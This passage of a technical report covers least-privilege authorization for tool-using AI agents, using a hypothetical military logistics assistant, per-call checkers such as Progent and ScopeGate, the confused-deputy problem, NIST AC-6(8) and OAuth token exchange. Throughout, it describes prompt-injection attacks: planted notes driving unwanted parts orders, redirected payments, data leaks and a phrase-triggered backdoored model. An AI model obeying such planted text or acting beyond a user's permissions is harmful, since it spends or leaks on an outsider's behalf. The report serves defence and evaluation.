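The plan still comes from a model that an attacker may have influenced. If the plan includes more permissions than the task needs, the request will too, and only the user can stop it. Zhu and colleagues used simulated users to estimate how often people would have to confirm requests over three months of Gmail use. Between 18 and 60 percent of requests required a confirmation, depending on the user's habits.

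One way to keep attackers out of this step is to set the limit before the agent reads anything they could have written. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that sets a limit on authority for the whole task before repository text or tool output is available. Sub-agents can receive only authority within that limit. If the assistant worked this way, nothing in T-204's record could widen its access. The drawback is that this would include genuine notes, such as a reference to the same fault in another unit's truck. The assistant would have to go back to the mechanic, who may have no right to see the other unit's records anyway.

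Per-task grants are only as precise as the permissions available. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that an OAuth permission covers a kind of operation, such as ordering parts, and not the particular order a user wants. It proposes deriving the authorization, including specific values, from the user's words. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* objects that those words can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended.

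Withdrawing permissions late can undo much of the benefit. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call from maintaining least privilege over a grant's whole lifetime. Suppose the assistant's 2,000 daily questions arrive at random times and are spread evenly over the 40 units, so that each unit accounts for 50 a day. Permission to read a given unit's records is then open about 7 percent of the time if each grant lasts two minutes, and about 88 percent of the time if each lasts an hour, which is close to a standing permission.

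### Checking each call

Per-call authorization checks the exact call the model has written, including its arguments, against a set of rules before anything runs, then allows the call, refuses it or asks a person. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) writes each rule as a tool name, the word "allow" or "forbid", and conditions on the arguments. Its software applies "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. The model receives an explanation of the refusal and can try something else.

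When a supply officer is logged in, the assistant's rule for orders might be:

```
allow place_parts_order when
    unit is the unit in the officer's login record
    and part_type is hydraulic, brake or filter
    and quantity x catalogue price is at most $500
otherwise refuse
```

For the supply officer of unit 17, it would give these results:

| Order the model proposes | Decision |
|---|---|
| Unit 17, one hydraulic pump at $420 | Allow |
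| Unit 23, one hydraulic pump at $420 | Refuse, wrong unit |
| Unit 17, one radio at $300 | Refuse, part type not on the list |
| Unit 17, two hydraulic pumps at $420 each | Refuse, $840 is over the limit |

The officer's unit comes from the login record and the price from the parts catalogue. If the model supplied either value, planted text could change it. The software also has to send exactly the request it checked, because the rule would not be applied to a quantity changed after the check.

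This rule would allow 20 separate orders for one pump each, worth $8,400 in total. A limit of $1,000 per unit per day would stop the third order, but the software would have to keep a running total. It would also have to reserve the money before sending each order, or two simultaneous orders could both use the same remaining amount. Even then, an attacker might get the assistant to order one pump that nobody needs. Shi and colleagues say Progent cannot prevent attacks like this, because the call stays within the task's permissions.

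*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) adds a signed token for each approved call. In its sample rule for a bank transfer, the token lasts 30 seconds and works once, and the agent must first hold permission to check the balance. The recipient must appear in a trusted source, such as the user's instruction, and not only in a document the agent has read. The logistics assistant could treat delivery addresses the same way.

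AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score by 30 percent after each refused or anomalous call. With the default settings, the score starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.56 after one such call, and three in a row shut the agent down completely. The sample transfer rule requires a score of at least 0.8. Each normal call closes only 1 percent of the gap to a perfect score, so an agent would need 79 of them to get back to 0.8 after a single refusal. This contains a hijacked agent quickly, but it also gives attackers a way to cause an outage. Someone who could not get the assistant to order parts might still plant text that led to three refused calls in a row, leaving mechanics in 40 units without the assistant.

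This kind of checker protects only the calls that pass through it. Developers can put Progent inside the agent's software, where it covers every tool, or run it as a separate relay, which requires no changes to the agent but misses the agent's built-in tools.

### Separating reading from writing

An agency can also split the assistant into two agents, one that reads maintenance records but has no permission to order, and another that places orders but never sees the records' text. When the supply officer asks for whatever part T-204 needs, the reading agent returns a part number and a quantity. Ordinary software checks their format, and the ordering agent uses them to prepare the order.

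To answer the mechanic's question, the reading agent needs only one of its 40 permissions, so its excess is still 97.5 percent. But the weighted excess falls from 1,119 to 39, because the agent exposed to planted text can no longer spend money.

Zhu and colleagues describe two earlier systems, CaMeL and PFI, in which one model plans the steps from the user's trusted request and another turns untrusted text into structured data, so the text cannot alter the plan. Zhu and colleagues object that the models can still make mistakes.

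Planted text can still change the data. A false maintenance entry might lead the reading agent to report a need for 40 pumps, and the ordering agent could not detect the error. The value limit in the per-call rule would catch that order. A free-text remarks field would be worse, because the reading agent could pass along a planted instruction in it.

The two agents also need separate processes and keys, in line with AC-6(4), or an intruder in one can use the permissions of both. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how permissions spread across several agents can combine. If the ordering agent will place any order the reading agent requests, the two together can do what the single assistant could. AgentCap addresses this by giving messages between agents no authority. An agent can pass on a permission only through a separate signed token, which cannot cover more actions or last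 longer than the agent's own token.

### Hiding a tool and checking a call

The runtime can leave some tools out of the list it sends to the model. If the list for a mechanic omits the ordering tool, the model is much less likely to attempt an order. But a planted instruction could name the tool, and the model could then write a call to it. Hiding the tool protects the ordering system only if the runtime also refuses calls to tools that were not on the list. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, finds that common agent frameworks conflate these two steps by default.

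Hiding tools from an agent cannot help when the user's task and the attack need the same tool. Sharma and colleagues give an example from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks in which some of the text an agent reads contains planted instructions. A user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, which should rise from 1,100 to 1,200. Instructions planted in the notice tell the agent to redirect a different scheduled payment to the attacker's account. Both changes use the tool for updating scheduled payments. The agent needs that tool to correct the rent, so only a check on the payment number and recipient can distinguish the two calls.

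*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) presents a more selective way of hiding tools, called risk-aware causal gating. Each tool has a description of what it needs, what it produces and how risky it is. At every step, software looks for a route from the current state to the user's goal and shows the model only the tools for the next step, so a model asked to summarize an email never sees the tool for sending one. The software also withholds a risky tool until a trusted source has confirmed a required fact, such as an email's recipient.

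The software gives each route a score and chooses the lowest:

```
score = number of steps + λ x total risk
```

Low-risk tools count as 0, medium-risk tools as 1 and high-risk tools as 4. The operator sets λ (lambda). At the default of 2, one high-risk tool adds as much to the score as eight extra steps, so the software takes a longer, safer route when there is one.

### Who writes the rules

No single person knows enough to write the rule for parts orders. The owner of the ordering system knows the spending limits, the supply branch knows which parts a unit may order, and the developer knows what the tool's arguments mean. Progent lets several parties contribute rules with different priorities. An agency-wide ban on orders above $500 would then apply even if a developer or user wrote a lower-priority rule allowing them.

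People can write general rules like this one, but not new rules for each of 2,000 questions a day, so Progent has a model write those. The model first reads the user's request and the list of tools and writes rules for the task. After each tool call, it decides whether the rules may need changing. It decides this without seeing the tool's result, which could contain planted text, but it does see the result if it then writes new rules.

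*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) analyzed an earlier version of Progent and warned that text planted in a result could lead the model to loosen the rules. Progent now uses a solver, a program that can prove whether the old rules already allowed every call that the new rules allow. If they did, the change takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval, as 6 percent of updates did in tests on AgentDojo.

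The solver shows that a change adds permissions but does not determine whether the task requires them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts. Many of those requests were probably reasonable, but a person who nearly always approves may not notice an unreasonable one.

Models sometimes choose too many permissions and sometimes too few. Zhu and colleagues gave several models a plan and asked for the smallest set of permissions that would be enough to carry it out. Proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that set 70 to 83 percent of the time, while two open models found it 20 to 34 percent of the time. For tasks that involved several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 12 percent more operations than necessary on average, and the open model Qwen 3's choices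 allowed more than twice as many as necessary. Newer models may do better.

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tested a similar skill on 120 terminal tasks, where models had to specify which files an agent could read, write or run. According to the summary in *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), leading models left out permissions that the task needed and granted unused or sensitive ones. Telling a model to be stricter would therefore not fix its rules, because it might leave out even more of the permissions the task needs.

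A model can instead check each call as it arrives. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), Anthropic's two-stage classifier for coding agents reduces how many prompts users see, but it missed about nine of 52 actions (17 percent) in which an agent had overstepped.

For the logistics assistant, a model could draft one rule for each common type of request, and the system owners could correct and approve the drafts. The owners would have perhaps a dozen rules to read, and no text from a maintenance record could influence those rules.

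### Results of experiments

Iyer and Suresh Babu tested risk-aware causal gating on their own benchmark of 100 simulated tools. They wrote 80 tasks in which a risky tool was tempting and planted three differently worded instructions in each, for 240 attempted attacks. Instead of a model, they used a simple program that obeyed a planted instruction whenever the tool it named was visible. The attacks succeeded every time when all the tools were visible, 25 percent of the time when only tools useful for the next step were visible, and never with gating. The program completed every ordinary task in all three setups. With seven commercial and open models, the attacks again succeeded 25 percent of the time when only the useful tools were visible and never with gating.

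The 25 percent reflects the benchmark's design, because 20 of the 80 tasks contained a risky shortcut. Gating also depended on its settings. With λ at 0.5, the software chose the shortcuts and then blocked them, so half the tasks that required an authorized risky action failed. When the planted text could forge the confirmation that unlocked a tool, the attacks again succeeded 25 percent of the time. Gating does not check arguments, so an attacker could still try to change the recipient once the email tool was available.

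Shi and colleagues tested Progent on benchmarks written by other researchers. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the rules, and the software automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. Rules written from the user's request alone, with no later updates, reduced it to 2.5 percent, so the rules set before the agent read any outside text accounted for most of the reduction. When a person reviewed the rules and expansions, no attacks succeeded.

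| System | Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, before | After | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-aware causal gating | The developers' own | 100% | 0% | 100% before and after |
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent | ASB, a set of ten agent scenarios | 70.3% | 3.9% | About the same |

Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Attacks aimed at Progent itself, such as planted instructions to allow all tools, raised the success rate only slightly. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent is not designed to stop them. The attack success rate fell by fewer percentage points for models that were already more resistant. With Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 6.8 to 0.5 percent.

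AgentCap did at least as well with a newer model. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested it with GPT-5.4 on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions, and none succeeded. AgentCap also reduced the number of successful attacks on both benchmarks with GPT-4o. They ran each test only once, so the results do not show how much attack success rates vary between runs.

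*SkillScope* (2026) examined skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to an agent. It identified 6,590 of 68,312 published skills (nearly 10 percent) as over-privileged. In tests, constraining them cut unnecessary actions by 88.56 percent, and the agents still completed their legitimate tasks.

A low attack success rate does not establish least privilege, because an attack also fails when the model ignores a planted instruction, even if the rules would have allowed the call. Sharma and colleagues therefore bypassed the agent and, at each point where it could act, presented the defence with calls that the task did not need. They tested five defences on AgentDojo, including Progent, CaMeL and the automatic mode of the coding agent Claude Code, and found large differences in how much unnecessary access each left open. Two defences differed by less than 0.009 on the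 harm-weighted scale for this access, which runs from 0 to 1, but one completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks. Neither attack success nor task completion could have predicted how much access a defence left open.

An agency can test the assistant's rules in the same way, without waiting for the model to make a bad request. It could start with the four orders in the table above, lookups in other units, and orders just above and below $500. If a model makes any of the decisions, the agency should repeat the test, because Sharma and colleagues got different results when they changed the deciding model and when they asked the same questions again.

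Restrictions on the agent's environment can also affect how well it works. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict security policies. The mildest policy removed administrator rights, which corresponds to AC-6. The strictest also limited network connections and made most of the file system read-only. The effects on performance and cost varied by model, so an agency that tests its agent with broad permissions and tightens them just before deployment may make it work less well.

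## When the agent uses its own permissions for someone who lacks them

The logistics assistant serves mechanics and supply officers in 40 units, so its account will still have permissions that some of its users lack, however carefully an agency trims them. Any program in that position can become a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term with the story of a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) that destroyed its owner's billing records.

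### The compiler and the billing file

The compiler belonged to Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. It was stored in a directory called SYSX, along with STAT, a file where it recorded statistics on the language features people used. Tymshare let the compiler write to any file in SYSX so that it could update STAT. The user in Hardy's story did not have this permission, but could name a file for the compiler to write optional debugging output to.

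Tymshare also kept its billing records in SYSX, in a file called BILL. The user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence for SYSX. The debugging output then replaced the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them all. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but someone with proper access to SYSX might want output in it, and the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse to write only to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever an administrator added one.

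The code was correct until Tymshare granted the licence, and someone would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file to discover the problem. Service accounts have the same weakness. If an administrator gives the assistant's account access to a 41st unit, any user's request for that unit's records may now succeed, even though nobody has changed the lookup tool.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence. It was supposed to use the licence for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for choosing between them, so that a request to open BILL under the user's authority would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the computer used other methods to protect things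 other than files. The rules for opening a file also grew to contain fourteen "ands" and "ors". Every permission added created a security problem in some program that had been safe, and every restriction broke another program.

### Capabilities

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability, for STAT. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler another, for the file that should receive it. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no such capability to pass, and knowing the file's name would not be enough. The compiler would not need to choose which authority to use, because the capability for each file would already include it.

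Hardy reports that systems built on capabilities were usually smaller than equivalent ones, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. Hardy had expected capabilities to take up most of a computer's storage. Hardy's company had built one such system, KeyKOS, so Hardy was not a neutral source. Hardy also warned that systems that added capabilities to traditional permissions sometimes had the disadvantages of both. Agencies would face that problem because their records and ordering systems already use accounts and permissions.

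The assistant's tool calls have the same structure as the compiler's request. In a call for truck T-204, the model writes `"unit": "17"`, which is only a name, and the runtime separately attaches a credential that works for 40 units. If the model writes "23" instead, the same credential still works.

With capabilities, the mechanic's login would give the runtime a reference to unit 17's records and nothing else. The runtime would keep the reference and show the model a label for it, such as "records-A". The model could use that label in a call, but it would have no label for unit 23, and putting that unit's number in a request or a planted note would not create one. This works only if the reference comes from a system that checks what the mechanic may read. If the runtime creates the references from an account that can read everything, it becomes the confused deputy.

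### Two failures with the same name

Writers on agents use "confused deputy" for two failures. One is an unentitled request, in which a logged-in user asks for something they are not authorized to have and the agent provides it. The other is a planted instruction, in which someone else writes text that leads the agent to use its authority for an outsider's purpose.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, reserve the term "confused deputy" for requests that the requester isn't entitled to make, and define prompt injection separately. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) instead applies the term to an agent that has the authority to act but, because of injected content, uses it in a way nobody intended. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent uses the user's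 authority to act on content from a tool. The difference matters because a defence against unentitled requests may do nothing about prompt injection, and vice versa.

Siu and colleagues give a formal condition for an unentitled request. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, each consisting of someone or something and a resource it may use. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource and:

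```
(user, resource)  is not in R
(agent, resource) is in R
```

In their example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee cannot access the personnel database, but the agent can, for administrative work. The logistics assistant meets the same condition when the mechanic from unit 17 asks for a record from unit 23, because R contains (assistant, unit 23's records) but not (mechanic, unit 23's records).

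The condition also covers some behaviour that the owner wants. Tymshare's compiler was supposed to write statistics to STAT, although the users who ran it could not write there themselves. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) adds the requirement that the deputy act because of the user's request, but the compiler still meets the condition, because running it caused it to write the statistics. A command might also let any mechanic ask how many units have reported a certain fault, without letting mechanics open those units' records. An agency that checks for the condition therefore needs a list of intended exceptions.

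Siu and colleagues count an instruction as planted only if it came from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The second condition is needed because people often want an agent to follow outside text. If the supply officer asks the assistant to order whatever T-204's record calls for, a technician's note requesting a pump is a proper instruction. If the officer only asked when the pump was last replaced, and the note leads the assistant to order one, the note's request is a planted instruction.

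An outsider can also influence an action that the user did request. Suppose the officer asks for a pump and a maintenance note supplies the delivery address. Siu and colleagues describe a similar case in which a shopping agent follows a recipe website's instruction about which payment card to use. The purchase serves the user's request, so it does not meet their definition of injection, but they still count it as a violation because only the user should choose the card. The assistant therefore needs to check where the address came from as well as whether the officer wanted the pump.

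*Silent Egress* (2026), a study of how planted text can make agents leak data, says that the traditional confused deputy problem involves ambiguity about whose authority the program should use, whereas planted text creates ambiguity about what the user intended. The study also notes that the outsider doesn't need to know the format of the request. The user at Tymshare had to supply the exact name of the billing file, but someone who plants a note can describe an aim in ordinary language and leave the model to choose the tool and write the arguments.

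The requester who lacks permission can also be an agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and either asks another agent that has it to act or starts a helper agent that has it.

### Why the login check passes

Four questions about a call help distinguish these cases. In the table, the planted note prompts an order for unit 17. In both cases, the user had asked only about truck T-204's history.

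| Question | Mechanic requests unit 23's records | Planted note, mechanic logged in | Planted note, supply officer logged in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the assistant genuine? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May its account do this? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May the user do this? | No | No | Yes |
| Did the user ask for it? | Yes | No | No |

When the assistant uses its own service account, the target system can answer only the first two questions, and both answers are always yes. A mechanic from unit 23 could properly ask for the same record, and the assistant would send an identical request, so no one could tell from the request alone which mechanic was asking.

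If the records system also received the user's identity, for example through delegated access, it could answer the third question and refuse the mechanic's request. The ordering system could likewise refuse an order prompted by the planted note while the mechanic was logged in. But it would accept the same order while the supply officer was logged in, because the officer is allowed to order parts for unit 17. To refuse that order, the system would need to have a record of what the officer asked for, which neither an account name nor a list of permissions contains.

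*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes keeping two records for this reason. One shows who delegated authority to whom, and the other shows where each piece of content came from and where it may go. Tools appear in both because the agent needs authority to use them and the text they return may be hostile. Here, the delegation record would show that the mechanic has no authority over unit 23, and the content record would show that the idea of ordering a pump came from a maintenance note.

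Siu and colleagues make the second record more precise by specifying what information an ideal check would use, including which inputs acted as instructions for a given action. They acknowledge that this information is hidden inside the model's computation, so real defences can only estimate it. Checking the mechanic's permissions is much easier, because they are already recorded in a database.

### NIST's control on software with more privilege than its users

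Control enhancement AC-6(8) in the SP 800-53 catalogue addresses unentitled requests by requiring an agency to prevent the software it names from "executing at higher privilege levels than users executing the software". NIST acknowledges that some programs need elevated privileges to work. But if a program has more privileges than the people who invoke it, those people may indirectly gain privileges that the organisation never assigned to them. This happened at Tymshare, and it happens when the mechanic obtains unit 23's records.

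Enhancement AC-6(8) is not in any of NIST's default baselines for civilian systems, including the one for high-impact systems. CNSS adds it at every level of confidentiality and integrity, citing advanced persistent threats, but does not specify which software it covers. Because DoD uses the CNSS baselines, AC-6(8) applies to the logistics assistant by default, and the assistant's owners must decide which programs to name.

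FedRAMP fills in the blank for commercial cloud services with "any software except software explicitly documented". This wording covers programs that an agency might forget if it had to list them one by one. FedRAMP kept this value in its 2026 rules, though it removed most of the others it had assigned to NIST's controls. Cloudaware's *AC-6(8) Privilege Levels for Code Execution (H)*, a vendor's copy of the requirement, marks it for the High baseline only. Schellman, a compliance assessment firm, says the 2026 rules rename that level Class D.

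| Baseline | Includes AC-6(8) | Software covered |
|---|---|---|
| NIST Low, Moderate and High | No | The agency decides if it adds the control |
| CNSS, all confidentiality and integrity levels | Yes | Each organisation decides |
| FedRAMP High, now Class D | Yes | All software without a documented exception |

An agency documents an exception in the system's security plan. NIST treats the choice of which software to name as a tailoring decision, which needs a risk-based justification in the plan and the approval of the responsible officials. An agency can also choose a compensating control, meaning a different safeguard that reduces the same risk. An entry for the assistant might look like this:

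| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Software | Logistics assistant, its runtime and its service account |
| Privileges beyond its users' | Reads records and places orders for 40 units; each user has access to one unit, and mechanics cannot order |
| Reason | The records and ordering systems accept only one account for the assistant |
| Compensating control | Before each call, the runtime compares the unit and the action with the user's permissions |
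| Approval | Signed by the authorizing official; expires when the target systems can check users themselves |

The compensating control is important because FedRAMP's wording requires only that the provider document the software. A provider could therefore list an agent as an exception without adding any other protection against requests that users aren't entitled to make.

### Whether AC-6(8) covers a hosted agent

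AC-6(8) clearly fits a program like Tymshare's compiler, which a user starts on a shared computer. The logistics assistant runs on a server all day under an account that an administrator set up, and the mechanic only sends it messages. Its owner could therefore argue that the mechanic never executes the assistant. The owner could also argue that "privilege levels" refers to the difference between administrators and ordinary users, which would put the assistant and the mechanic on the same level because neither is an administrator.

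DISA's check supports this narrow reading. STIG Viewer's *V-203696* (2025) reproduces a DISA requirement, linked to AC-6(8), under which assessors verify that an operating system prevents software from running with more privilege than the users executing it. The requirement allows an organisation to exempt programs after a review. On the assistant's server, the runtime would pass because it would appear as an ordinary process without administrator rights. Its 80 permissions are in the records and ordering systems, which this check does not cover.

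NIST's text gives more support to a wider reading. The discussion refers to users "invoking" a program, which describes a mechanic sending a question as well as someone starting a compiler. Elsewhere in the access control family, NIST uses "privileges" to mean access authorizations, which would include permission to read one unit's records. The control's purpose also applies whether the assistant runs on a laptop or a server, because the mechanic gains the same extra access either way.

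The wider reading therefore seems right, but an assessor who uses only the operating-system check may never consider it. The agency can settle this by naming the assistant in its list for AC-6(8) and stating in the security plan that the comparison covers permissions in other systems. The assistant would then need an exception or a way to work with only the current user's permissions. The agency would have to handle the assistant's overnight stock checks separately, since no user is present to compare it with.

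Even under the wider reading, AC-6(8) cannot stop every planted instruction. Suppose the assistant has exactly the permissions of whoever is logged in. While it serves the mechanic, it can only read one unit's records, so a planted note cannot make it order anything. While it serves the supply officer, it can also order parts for that unit, so a planted note can cause an unwanted order even though the software never has more privilege than its user. The control still reduces the damage, because the note can make the assistant misuse at most two permissions instead of 80.

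### What agent frameworks check by default

Developers often build the runtime from a framework, a package of ready-made code that connects models to tools. If the framework checked each call, an agency might get some protection without writing its own checks. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic examined the published source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. Mellafe Zuvic looked for a check that ran automatically before any tool with outside effects, compared the values in the call with a policy, and refused calls that failed.

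By default, none of the three frameworks checked whether a particular use of a tool was allowed. The developer chose only which tools the agent could use.

| Framework | What it checks by default | What happens to the values the model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool exists and the arguments usually have the right format | They go to the tool |
| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | They go to the tool |
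| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The action is on an approved list and within the scope of the payment key | Amounts, customers and similar values go to the payment service |

A format check that rejects a word where the tool expects a number will still accept a correctly written account number that belongs to the wrong person. LangChain and LlamaIndex support human approval, but the developer has to set it up. The audit did not cover checks that Stripe's own servers might make after receiving a request.

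Mellafe Zuvic then tested the gap with real LangChain tools connected to a simulated merchant's account. The test used a fixed tool call instead of a model's output so that every run would be the same. The call was to redirect the merchant's payments to an unapproved account, and LangChain carried it out. A companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result. These tests show that the frameworks will carry out such a call, but they don't measure how often a model would write one.

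The proposed fix is ScopeGate, a program between the model and the tools that checks each call against a policy the operator writes. It refuses tools not in the policy, values not on an approved list, and payments above a limit. For some actions it also requires a trusted identifier to help prevent duplicates. If the check itself hits an error, ScopeGate refuses the call. ScopeGate does not use a language model, and Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from one, even when people prepare it in advance. This would rule out having a model draft rules for system owners to correct, a restriction that may be stricter than necessary when there are only a dozen rules to read.

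In the test with LangChain, ScopeGate refused the redirected payment. It also did well in the other tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 prepared attempts to get around the checks | All refused |
| 40 rounds against a model that saw the reason for each refusal | 29 unauthorized calls, all refused; the rest were malformed (9) or harmless (2) |
| 10 legitimate calls | All allowed |
| Payment agents using three different models, 10 trials each | Every model attempted the unauthorized payment in every trial, and ScopeGate refused them all |

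During development, the prepared attempts exposed an error in an earlier version of ScopeGate, which accepted a special value meaning "not a number" as a payment amount because the value did not count as greater than the limit. The 10 legitimate calls are too few to establish how often ScopeGate would obstruct real work. If it wrongly refused a quarter of all legitimate calls, it would still have about a 6 percent chance of allowing all 10. Mellafe Zuvic, who designed both ScopeGate and the tests, describes the results as limited to the attacks tested and the number of attempts made, and reports no attacks on working services.

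ScopeGate mainly addresses planted instructions, which is what the study means by "confused deputy". ScopeGate's published procedure checks a call against the operator's policy but not against the requesting user's permissions. A single policy for the logistics assistant would have to allow calls for all 40 units, so the mechanic's request for unit 23 would pass. The agency could prevent this by loading a separate policy for each user. Like Progent, ScopeGate cannot stop a planted instruction if the resulting call stays within the policy.

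### Whether a better-trained model could refuse

Evidence on planted instructions partly supports the objection that these controls are unnecessary because a well-trained model should recognise and refuse an improper request. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a companion test of 27 models, in which planted text presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 15 flagship models attempted the action 18.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 60.3 percent for the 12 cheaper models. Rates for individual models ranged from zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100 percent for GPT-4o mini. The choice of model clearly makes a large difference, and models released since June may do better still.

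The result also depends on how the attacker words the text. In a separate comparison, Mistral Large attempted the unauthorized action 2.7 percent of the time when the planted text made a crude demand, but 45.9 percent of the time when the text made the action seem part of the task. Gemma 3 12B's rate rose from zero to 57.1 percent. An agency that tests a model only with crude demands could wrongly conclude that it is safe. The comparison used one researcher's set of attacks and single-turn tasks, so the exact rates may not carry over to the logistics assistant.

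Even a low rate can matter for an agent that handles many requests. Suppose two of the assistant's 2,000 daily questions lead it to a record containing planted text. At the flagship average, the assistant would make an unauthorized call about every two and a half days, and at the average for cheaper models, it would make more than one a day. At a rate of 0.1 percent, it would make one about every 500 days. But these figures treat each exposure as independent, and an attacker who finds wording that works can use it again.

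A perfect score on a test does not establish that a model's failure rate is as low as 0.1 percent. The comparisons of crude and task-related text used between 46 and 74 cases for each of the three models that showed the largest increases. If a model resisted planted text in all 50 independent cases, its true failure rate could still be nearly 6 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the failure to separate instructions from data as a basic weakness in agent design and the main mechanism behind injection. The flagship results suggest that training can greatly reduce its effects. But training must also leave the model able to follow legitimate outside text, such as the technician's note that the supply officer asked it to act on. A model that ignored every instruction in a maintenance record would be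 safer but much less useful.

Training helps less with requests from people who lack permission, because the model may not have the facts it needs to recognize them. "Show me the record for T-310" is a proper request from a mechanic in that truck's unit but not from one in unit 17, and a model that does not know who is asking can only guess. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever gives them an instruction, so a model might not ask.

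Software that already has the mechanic's permissions can compare them with the request, and planted text cannot change the result. This makes software a better choice than the model for the check. If the runtime instead added the mechanic's unit and permissions to the conversation, a good model would probably refuse most improper requests, but planted text might still cause it to allow some.

A check outside the model also works when the model is compromised. Mellafe Zuvic gives the example of a model that someone has secretly trained to take a harmful action when a certain phrase appears in its input. Such a model might resist ordinary prompt injection well and pass every test that did not include the phrase. ScopeGate would still check the model's tool call against the policy, as it would any other call, and refuse it if it was not allowed.

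A model that resists injection is still worth paying for, especially where an improper action would fall within the user's own permissions. Checking the action against those permissions would not catch it, and the model's judgment may be the main protection against a small, plausible, unwanted order. An agency that later moves the assistant to a cheaper model should therefore repeat its injection tests, even if the tools and permissions stay the same.

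## Passing the user's authority through to the tool

The records system can reject the mechanic's request for unit 23's records only if it can identify the mechanic as the requester. In delegated access, the runtime sends the mechanic's name in an access token. The agency's identity provider signs the token, so neither the model nor a planted note can change the name in it. The standard way to get such a token is OAuth token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020 as RFC 8693.

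### How token exchange works

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a request in which a program hands in one or two tokens and receives a new one. For the mechanic's question about truck T-204, the exchange could go like this:

1. The mechanic logs in through the identity provider, which gives the assistant's runtime a token naming the mechanic. That token is valid only at the assistant.
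2. The model writes a call to look up T-204. The runtime sends the identity provider the mechanic's token (the subject token) and the assistant's own token (the actor token). It also specifies the target system and the access it wants.
3. The identity provider authenticates the runtime, checks both tokens, and decides whether the assistant may act for this mechanic. The mechanic's token can include a "may_act" field that names the assistant as a permitted representative.
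4. The identity provider issues a new, narrower token for the records system, and the runtime attaches it to the request.

Decoded, the new token might contain:

```
{ "iss": "agency-identity-provider",
  "aud": "maintenance-records",
  "sub": "mechanic-17",
  "act": { "sub": "logistics-assistant" },
  "scope": "records.read",
  "exp": 1796479800,
  "jti": "t-9f31" }
```

The subject ("sub") is the mechanic, and the "act" field identifies the assistant as the acting party. The audience ("aud") is the one system that should accept the token. The scope allows reading but not ordering. The expiry time ("exp") is written in seconds since the start of 1970 and corresponds to 14:10 UTC on December 5, 2026, ten minutes after issue. The other two fields identify the issuer and this particular token.

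The records system checks the signature, issuer, audience, expiry and scope. It then looks up which units the mechanic may read and returns the file for T-204. It would refuse a request for a file from unit 23.

RFC 8693 leaves several safeguards to the agency. An identity provider may accept exchange requests without authenticating the program that sends them, but then anyone who steals a token can trade it for others. The new token does not have to be narrower than the old one. A token for two systems and two scopes allows both scopes at both systems, so the runtime should request a separate token for each system. The exchange creates no lasting link between the old and new tokens, so the new one may keep working after the mechanic logs out.

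### Delegation and impersonation

If the runtime sends only the mechanic's token, the new token cannot name the assistant. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the records system cannot tell the assistant from the mechanic. In delegation, the assistant keeps its own identity and the token names both the assistant and the mechanic.

Impersonation does not necessarily give the assistant more access, since the token can have the same scope and expiry time. But the target system cannot treat the assistant differently from its user. It cannot set a lower spending limit for orders placed through the assistant, and it cannot block a hijacked assistant without also blocking the mechanic.

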